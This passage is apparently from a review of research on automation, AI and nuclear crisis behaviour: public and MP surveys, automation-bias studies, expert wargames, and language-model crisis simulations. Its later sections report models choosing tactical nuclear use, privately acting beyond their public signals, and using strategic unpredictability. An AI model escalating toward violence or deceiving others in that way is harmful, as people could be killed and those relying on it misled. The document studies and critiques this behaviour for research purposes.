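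Schwartz and Horowitz then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also asked whether respondents would support Britain joining NATO in crossing it, which measures the threat's effectiveness.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British respondents. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read the human-controlled version. They were also less willing to defy Putin, and 20 percent strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Still, 42 to 47 percent of respondents supported defying him, depending on the version.

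The second study, in February 2024, repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and milder wording. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might let a person override it. For the third study, in October 2024, they surveyed 117 Members of Parliament. To get more information from such a small group, they showed each member both versions in random order.

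| Effect of automation | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

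Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence somewhat inconsistent. In their theory, automation makes people back down by making a threat more credible. Both effects appeared clearly only in the first study, which had the strongest wording. In the second, people found the automated threat more credible but were not significantly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more credible.

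### Why MPs might yield to a threat they find no more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God because wrongly disbelieving could mean eternal damnation. An MP who is unsure how likely nuclear war is may likewise prefer to back down and accept a limited loss.

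This explanation requires more than standard rational-choice theory. Suppose one MP is sure that the chance of nuclear use is 39 percent, and another thinks it equally likely to be 10 or 68 percent. Both face an average chance of 39 percent, so they should make the same decision if they value the outcomes in the same way. The second MP would be more cautious only if uncertainty about the odds were itself a reason for caution. Many people do seem to feel this way, but the bargaining model leaves out this psychological tendency.

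MPs might also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test either explanation. The difference could also be due to chance, since nine points is only about ten MPs.

Making a nuclear threat explicit may affect respondents more than automating it. Schwartz and Horowitz report in *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the article, that respondents first read a vaguer warning in which Putin told NATO to stay away without mentioning nuclear weapons. After this warning, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent. The explicit threat raised their estimate to between 38 and 39 percent, and automation added less than one percentage point. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, the MPs' average rose from 2.5 after the vague warning to 2.8 after the human-controlled threat and 3.0 after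 the automated one.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make the public see Russia as more threatening, favour higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament, but in the first study it had no significant effect on any of these. The same comparison helps to explain why. Fear of Russia was already high, and support for disarmament already low, after any explicit nuclear threat, which left little room for automation to change them. Explicit threats did produce all three reactions when compared with the vague warning. An automated threat would therefore provoke these reactions if the leader had so far only hinted at nuclear war, but would add little if the leader had already threatened it openly. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask MPs these questions.

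The public's greater fear of accidents might discourage a government from building such a system, but in brinkmanship a higher risk of accidents also gives the other side more reason to back down.

### What a confirmed machine leaves out

Respondents read that intelligence agencies have confirmed that the system is on, so they do not have to wonder whether Putin is bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare strong forms of both threats. They acknowledge that a real state would struggle to prove that its system was on. It would not share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and other governments would doubt that a leader had given up control.

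Moscow would also be tempted to bluff. Suppose NATO has an even chance of staying out after an ordinary nuclear threat, and a believable claim of automation raises this to 60 percent. If Moscow would never carry out the ordinary threat, making it is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Pretending to have switched on a machine is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, while actually switching one on is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −340, even if it never mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The real machine would be better than the ordinary bluff only if NATO were more than about 95 percent likely to stay out. The changes of opinion in the surveys are much too small to suggest a probability that high.

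NATO can do the same calculation, so it has good reason to disbelieve the announcement. This is the problem of private information again.

A desperate leader might prefer the real machine. If NATO's intervention would bring down the government, and the leader counts that as a loss of 800, the ordinary threat is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 800 = −350, slightly worse than the machine's −340. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise think that claims of automation would be more believable from a leader who was losing on the battlefield, or from an autocrat who was known to distrust the military. A test of the system, a public announcement, or evidence from the other side's own spies could also make them more believable.

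They argue that NATO would not need to be certain that the machine was real. The earlier calculation supports them, since a 10 percent chance was enough to keep one member out. But their surveys do not show that people would react to such uncertainty this way, because everyone who read the automated version was told that the system was on. If the effect in the first study shrank in proportion to belief, a 30 percent chance that the claim was true would raise the perceived risk of nuclear use by about 4 points instead of 12.

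The surveys also record individual opinions about a single threat, whereas a real cabinet would have advisers, allies and time to ask questions. Britain could answer with a threat of its own, and if both sides automated their responses, neither could back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend these systems, and they expect most leaders to avoid them. They think the temptation is strongest for states that fear losing their leaders and communications in a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI dangerously when they are confident of their second-strike capability. This adds a risk to the AI race, because a government that fears being disarmed by advanced AI might automate its own weapons, even if Fearon is right that AI could not disarm a nuclear power.

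### When people follow a machine's advice

A leader who keeps the final decision may still do whatever a computer recommends. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This tendency can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that deserves trust.

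People have died both when crews relied on automated systems and when they rejected them. In 2003, errors by the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' standard practice of relying on the automatic settings also contributed. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

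In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied these errors with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was correct.

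Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time, which understates the influence of the advice. The advice was wrong about half the time, so it should have contradicted people's first answers in about half the rounds. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched in nearly half of those rounds.

People with a moderate background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it, relied on AI most. Their estimated chance of switching their answer on an AI's advice peaked at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people who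 know slightly more trust it too readily, and experts know when to check it.

How often people switch their answers is an imperfect measure, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Somebody who switches less may have better judgment or may just be stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for better judgment. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

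Soldiers might do better than the public because of their training, or worse because they have to act fast. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the other group. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and they were less inclined to think AI was more accurate than people.

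Kahn and colleagues think military education may have made the cadets better judges of when to trust AI, although they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is another plausible explanation. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52 percent for the comparison group, and people who are good at a task need less advice. In the nine-country study, those with perfect practice scores also switched less often than those who got every practice aircraft wrong. Timing may also have mattered, because the cadets took the test three years later than the comparison group, after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar.

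Neither experiment put a head of government under pressure, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. But leaders in a crisis depend on reports from people whose jobs resemble this task. Better AI may also make those people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people over-relied more often on consistently accurate systems than on systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an AI wrongly reports an attack, and the warning reaches the president only if three officers, each judging independently, accept it in turn. If each officer has a 50 percent chance of catching the error, the false warning gets through 12.5 percent of the time. If the system has been reliable for years, and each officer now accepts four warnings in five without question and catches half the errors among the rest, it gets through 73 percent of the time.

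## Wargames with national security professionals

The threat surveys and the aircraft-identification task recorded what people decide on their own, but officials in a real crisis argue with each other first. A wargame reproduces some of that argument by having a group of players take the roles of officials or officers and settle on a response to an invented crisis within a time limit.

### How a game becomes an experiment

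In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) explains that games are useful for studying new weapons because there are few real cases, governments classify much of the data, and researchers cannot observe the same crisis with and without the weapon. A game records both the players' decisions and the discussion behind them, so a researcher can check whether players gave the reasons a theory predicts.

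Most wargames give every player the same information, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of any single detail. Lin-Greenberg instead ran one scenario several times with different teams and randomly varied one fact between them. Members of a team decide together, so each team counts as one observation, and the study's 28 experts provided only seven observations.

Nobody dies in a wargame, so players may take risks they would avoid in reality. Still, they do seem to take the exercise seriously. Thomas Schelling, who planned many games for the US government, thought it was hard to be immersed in a scenario without starting to feel that it could be real. A wargame can show that a course of action is plausible, but not how likely it is.

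### A rival whose AI is unknown

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran in early 2023 to test whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes a crisis worse. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security.

All of them played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a second nuclear power, Purple State. Both nuclear powers had a second-strike capability. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them briefings that differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI. One group learned how Purple State's AI compared with Green State's. The other knew that Purple State used AI, but not how its government and armed forces relied on it. Purple State followed a script and escalated regardless of what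 the players did.

| Round | Purple State's move | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a crisis with Orange State | None in the average severity of the response |
| 2 | Fires about 40 cruise missiles at two Orange State bases, killing four Green State advisers among others | None in the perceived risk of nuclear escalation |
| 3 | Strikes bases across both countries and threatens to use nuclear weapons | None in perceived nuclear risk, but the uninformed group retaliates harder with conventional weapons |

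In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 that mixed diplomacy, information campaigns, economic pressure and military moves. The informed group chose the mildest kind of response ten times and the uninformed group four times. Moderate responses made up 36 percent of the informed group's choices and 60 percent of the uninformed group's. Informed players expected Purple State's systems to pick up weak signals, while uninformed players wanted to probe what those systems could do.

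By the third round, the informed group was still choosing limited strikes that left Purple State a way out. The uninformed group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", using a heavier conventional strike to make up for what the group did not know.

This partly supports the theory's claim that private information is dangerous, but the mechanism differs. In Fearon's model, a state that underestimates its rival offers too little, and the rival fights. Here the state that lacked information hit harder, partly to test its rival. Uncertainty also made no clear difference until the fighting was well under way.

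Both the positive result and the negative ones are uncertain. CSIS compared the groups in at least six ways. Even if the briefing had no effect, six independent comparisons would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level. The study could also have missed a real effect. If 40 percent of such experts would respond harshly when they knew about the rival's AI, and 70 percent when they did not, a study with 29 players would fail to detect that difference more often than not. The players also talked to each other, so by Lin-Greenberg's standard the study had far fewer than 29 observations.

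CSIS goes too far when it presents the first round as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the round only compared players who knew about that AI with players who didn't. CSIS suggests adding a rival without AI in future games. Purple State's moves were also fixed in advance, so its machines could not misread a signal or return fire within seconds, which many people fear AI might do in a crisis.

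The discussions are more informative than the statistics. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and ships, and both worried that Purple State's warning systems might classify these as preparations to attack. Some players were reassured that war is rare, because a system trained on past crises should treat it as an unlikely explanation for the deployments. That reasoning holds only if the system also has an accurate estimate of how often a worried but peaceful state makes the same move.

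Informed players were wary of attacking the large data centres that process Purple State's intelligence. These often stand next to power and telecommunications facilities that civilians need, and the players feared that hitting them would draw Purple State further into the war. Their caution suggests that threatening data centres may not be a good way to deter an AI breakthrough. The players hesitated even though Purple State had already killed Green State personnel, whereas a government that sabotaged a rival's AI project would be starting the conflict.

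### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg designed the wargame to find out whether the absence of a crew explains this kind of difference in response.

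The players had military experience and worked in teams of three to five, acting as planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

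None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes on Katunia, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. Lin-Greenberg does not draw statistical conclusions from so few games, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35.

The drone teams joked about the loss. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one army officer said. They proposed diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. But they worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, because Katunia might shoot at a crewed aircraft next. The teams that lost a crew were angrier, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. They also tried to limit the damage. On one team, a cyber officer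 wanted to position forces before using any. The others overruled that proposal, but they also rejected a plan to hit a whole company of missile launchers and chose to strike a single launcher.

The games support the reasoning behind tripwire forces, which is that soldiers' deaths commit a government to respond in a way that the loss of machines does not. They fit less well with a purely rational account of retaliation. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who favoured a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued. A rescue prevents most of the human harm, so the officers must have been reacting to something else, perhaps a shared sense that firing on people is unacceptable.

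Milder retaliation does not guarantee fewer wars. Lin-Greenberg used another wargame to show that players are more willing to shoot at drones if they expect little retaliation. Suppose a rival shoots down 2 of every 100 crewed flights, and 90 percent of those losses lead to air strikes. That is 1.8 rounds of strikes per 100 flights. If the rival shoots down 10 of every 100 drones, but only 10 percent of those losses lead to strikes, there is 1 round per 100 flights. But if the government flew twice as many missions because no crew was at risk, there would be 2 rounds, slightly more than with crewed flights. In a later book, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". These extra steps are useful if leaders go no further, but they also make it easier to start escalating.

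### From remote control to autonomy

The Predator in the game was remotely piloted, unarmed, and the target of the attack. An autonomous weapon might differ in all three respects.

An article in The Forge, an Australian military publication, argues that autonomous and automated systems are destabilising despite Lin-Greenberg's findings. Its first reason is that leaders take more risks when they have no crew to lose. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel destroyed it and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel then struck air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. President Trump ordered an air strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and approved a cyberattack instead.

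These cases weaken Lin-Greenberg's result less than the article implies. The United States held back in 2019, and Trump stressed that nobody had been in the drone. In 2018 Israel was responding to an armed intrusion, which the wargame did not cover, and the exchange grew much worse after Israel lost a crewed jet. The cases do support the more modest point that uncrewed aircraft tempt states into provocations.

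The article's second reason is that a rival may mistake a machine's error for a decision. Its main example is the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner, which it blames on the ship's combat system, although Kahn and colleagues blame the crew. Either way, Ayatollah Khomeini called the shootdown a "barbaric massacre", and Iranian leaders still bring it up. A government that suffers such an error has lost people, however few of its own people the attacker put at risk. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that it would retaliate hard, even if nobody had ordered the attack.

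The third concern is speed. The restraint Lin-Greenberg observed came from half an hour of discussion, in which players could ask whether losing a Predator drone justified a war. If a drone were shot down and nearby drones automatically fired back at the launcher, that discussion would begin after the retaliation.

### Games about the race for advanced AI

RAND built a game called Breakwater, in which the United States and China compete to build AGI, to study the shift in power at the centre of the argument about preventive war. Drones and battlefield algorithms do not create that shift. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game is meant to show when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks that players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND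 presents the results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can suggest what to test but are not yet a test of the theory.

RAND has run its other AGI exercises more often. Players in these act as the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. It opens with intelligence that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

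Players who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's analysis of preventive attack. Players in the same room with the same briefing also divided as the race models predict. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. In effect, the first group was playing a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second a Stag Hunt.

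However, RAND did not assign these beliefs at random. Someone who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favour confrontation. Giving teams different intelligence estimates, as CSIS did, would help separate the effect of the belief from that of prior distrust. An aggressive response in these games could also mean building faster rather than attacking.

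A second scenario, Cyber Surprise, came closer to a preventive attack. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions held in 2025, some with former senior officials. In the scenario, China has a new AI system that finds and repairs software weaknesses, and American spies start to lose their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and evidence suggests but doesn't prove that China is responsible. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it vanished, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it".

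This is the logic of a commitment problem. But in the two-period example of preventive war, doubt about whether the shift would happen could keep the peace, whereas these players acted despite having little reliable intelligence about the Chinese system or even comparable American ones. They may have done so because sabotage risked less than war. In that example, preserving the old balance is worth 60 to the declining state. If there is a 50% chance that the shift is real and a 50% chance that sabotage would stop it, the attempt is worth 15. That would not justify a war, but it could justify a cyberattack with an expected loss of 10. The players were also responding to attacks on their own country, so their choices are weaker evidence of what a government at peace would do.

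Deterrence theory fared worse in RAND's games, because it assumes that a state knows whom to punish. The attackers in Cyber Surprise might have been the Chinese government, an AI system outside its operators' control or a third party. Another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China stirs up American anger about AI and job losses and then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act on the answer. Mueller's fear that states will be tempted by sabotage they think they can hide looks well founded, though this evidence comes only from players responding to attacks in a two-hour game.

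### Opponents who are not following a script

Wargames in which Americans play against a scripted enemy cannot show how a real one would read their moves. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One episode cannot show how common these misreadings are, but it does show that a signal can be misread even when people make all the decisions. Both CSIS and Lin-Greenberg call for games with more players from outside the United States.

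Replacing human players with computer models can also change a wargame's outcome. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a comparison of expert players with language models co-written by the wargame researcher Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, reports that when the US military first tried this substitution, play became more "rational" but also included more nuclear use. Human restraint in these games may therefore come partly from fears and taboos that the computer models left out. CSIS's players retaliated without nuclear weapons even in the third round, but deterrence would explain that equally well, since their opponent could have destroyed them in return.

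## Crisis simulations played by language models

Language models can now play a national leader in plain English, which makes it easy to run a simulated crisis many times. Jacquelyn Schneider co-wrote two early studies of this kind, both published in 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated at first, whatever the starting point, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. In rare cases, arms races between the countries ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

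In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' responses.

### Payne's crisis game

Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, reports on a longer and more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

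On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, publicly signaled what it intended to do, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see or respond to the other's signal and action until the next turn.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 rungs, adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. It runs from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each rung a number between −95 and 1,000, with the first use of a nuclear weapon at 450, but showed the models only the descriptions.

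Territory shifted towards the state that took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A state won the game if it gained a lead of five points. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the state with more territory won.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a state took an action at the nuclear level, even just a threat, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the computer would move the action up by one to three rungs. Only the state that had the accident knew it was accidental.

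### What the models did

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched its signals | 72% | 50% | 75% |

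The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. Across the tournament, actions matched signals about 70 percent of the time. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels they went beyond its signals in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Rival models had records of Claude's recent moves that showed this pattern, but they failed to adapt.

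In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in only one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of its eight games. If deadlines had no effect on which six of the twelve games it won, the chance of all six wins coming in games with deadlines would be about 3 percent.

The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, such as a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne accepts that the effects of the deadline and the scenario cannot be fully separated. However, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier runs of a scenario about an imminent first strike when no deadline was enforced, which favours the deadline explanation.

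A known last turn also changes which choices are rational. Suppose that winning is worth 100, and a state that is about to lose thinks a nuclear strike would give it a 30 percent chance of winning. On the last turn the strike is worth 30, because the game ends before the victim can retaliate. If the strike also carried a 20 percent risk of retaliation, valued at −1,000, it would be worth 30 − 200 = −170. On the final turn of a race for minerals, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind, had no later turn in which to recover, and would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons. It may have been responding correctly to the rules of the game rather than losing its restraint under pressure.

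The game reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, but the accident rule raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. The prompt for that scenario included a warning that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation.

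No model chose any of the eight concessions, which range from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The closest the models came was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of their actions. This option is neutral on the ladder, although it would be a concession for a state that had seized territory.

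The scoring offers a simpler explanation for the models' refusal to concede than anything in their training. If a rival plays 100, a state that proposes a ceasefire (−15) faces a gap of 115 and loses more territory than a state that plays 0, which faces a gap of 100. The game also has no bargaining range, so the two sides cannot end it with a compromise. One side's gain is always the other's loss, and although fighting wears down the armies, dead citizens and ruined cities do not count in the final score. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a reasonable settlement if one were available.

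The scoring does not fully explain the models' behavior, because GPT-5.2 faced the same rules and still held back in the open-ended games. When it played against itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even though one slowly lost territory for 40 turns. The game at least tests whether a model stays restrained when restraint means losing.

### What the 95 percent figure means

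The study's best-known figure, 95 percent, has been used in several senses. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it both for nuclear signalling and, in a quotation from Payne, for tactical nuclear use. In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, and at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 percent. Each figure represents 20 of 21 games and is consistent with the results for individual models. The only game in which neither side crossed the tactical-use threshold was the long game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

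The figure for nuclear use may still be too high. It covers every action from 450 upwards, and two of the actions above that level are only threats to destroy cities. Payne's appendix lists three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those cases came from three separate games and nobody later fired a nuclear weapon in any of them, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent. In that case, Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* slightly overstated the result by reporting a detonation in 20 of 21 matches.

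A more serious mistake is to treat a share of games as a share of decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary otherwise sceptical of such research, states that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. In the appendix, Payne counts 28 actions at or above the nuclear threshold that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also reached the threshold on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 actions, or 11 percent.

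Games averaged about 16 turns, which gave the two players a combined 32 chances to cross the threshold. If each action had an independent 9 percent chance of crossing it, at least one action would do so in 95 percent of games.

A similar confusion affected the figure for deterrence. Across all 268 nuclear-level actions, including signals, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. After actions at or above the threshold for tactical use, it de-escalated 18 percent of the time according to the study's main text and 14 percent according to its appendix. Payne's blog post about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25 percent as the rate after tactical use, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) also applies that figure to nuclear use.

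### How the results compare with Schelling, Kahn and Jervis

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and their opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 27 percent of the time. But Payne does not compare this with how often opponents de-escalated when they had not been threatened, so we can't tell whether the threats made de-escalation more or less likely.

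The rules also gave states no way to bind themselves to carry out a threat, and a model that broke its word lost only credibility. Fearon's theory predicts that rivals will give such threats little weight. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude only 34, with almost the same success.

The accident rule is closer to Schelling's brinkmanship. A state that takes ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10 percent risk, has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that a rival who thought them reckless might back down, which is Schelling's "rationality of irrationality". Gemini wrote about unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns.

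Kahn looked for firebreaks, steps on the escalation ladder that both sides recognise as different in kind. All three models identified the first use of a nuclear weapon as such a step but often took it anyway. They usually stopped short of all-out war. Claude threatened strategic strikes in 64 percent of its games but never carried one out.

Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that helps restrain human leaders, or that they have learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. He also suggests that the nuclear taboo among humans may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis between great powers has yet put enough pressure on it to break it.

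Jervis's work on misperception fits some of the results well. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next actions by an average of 43 points on the ladder, while Gemini overestimated its opponents' by 55. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack.

Payne also sees misperception in how the models handled accidents. They mistook their rivals' accidents for deliberate aggression, and no model told a rival that its own escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so.

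Neither is clearly a mistake. Suppose that 10 percent of a rival's nuclear-level actions are accidents, and that it deliberately goes beyond its signal in 60 percent of the rest, much as Claude did. When it exceeds its signal, the chance of an accident is then only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 16 percent. Saying it was an accident would not help much either, because a state that had escalated on purpose could say the same.

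### Prompts, few games and older models

The prompts supplied some of the reasoning that Payne attributes to the models. They described one state's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. When Gemini played this leader and called its reputation for unpredictability a tool, it was partly repeating its prompt.

The same problem affects the evidence on preventive attack. Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But Claude's reasoning cites an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". The models could follow the logic of a closing window when the prompt described one, but the games do not establish whether they would recognise a commitment problem by themselves.

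Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive style whichever state it played, and that three models behaved very differently with the same prompts. This is good evidence that the prompts alone did not produce the differences between models. The prompts may still have raised the overall rate of nuclear use, because warnings to every player against backing down could make all of them more aggressive.

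Some of the broader conclusions rest on very few games. Payne argues that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, citing a game in which two copies of Claude trusted each other's signals and went from the start of a crisis to a knockout in seven turns. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game was the most peaceful in the tournament. Each pair played only one game, so neither result supports a general rule.

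Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested, as he expected they soon would, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when the study came out. The rates for individual models are therefore mainly of historical interest. How far such results depend on the design of the test is a more lasting question, which other experiments in 2026 help to answer.

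### Advice on a single decision

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models to recommend one course of action to a government, whereas in Payne's game a model plays a leader who has to win. The researchers, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios based on scholarship about real crises. Escalation was the subject of 76 scenarios, and 25 each covered arms control, a rival's nuclear programme and the decision to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was asking for advice and how the prompt described the danger, then put each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

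In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in about 8 to 22 percent of answers.

Part of the gap between this and 95 percent comes from counting decisions instead of games. If each of two players had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would use them in 48 percent of 16-turn games. The rest probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the instruction to win.

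The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. The models that most often recommended nuclear options, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the least consistent. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

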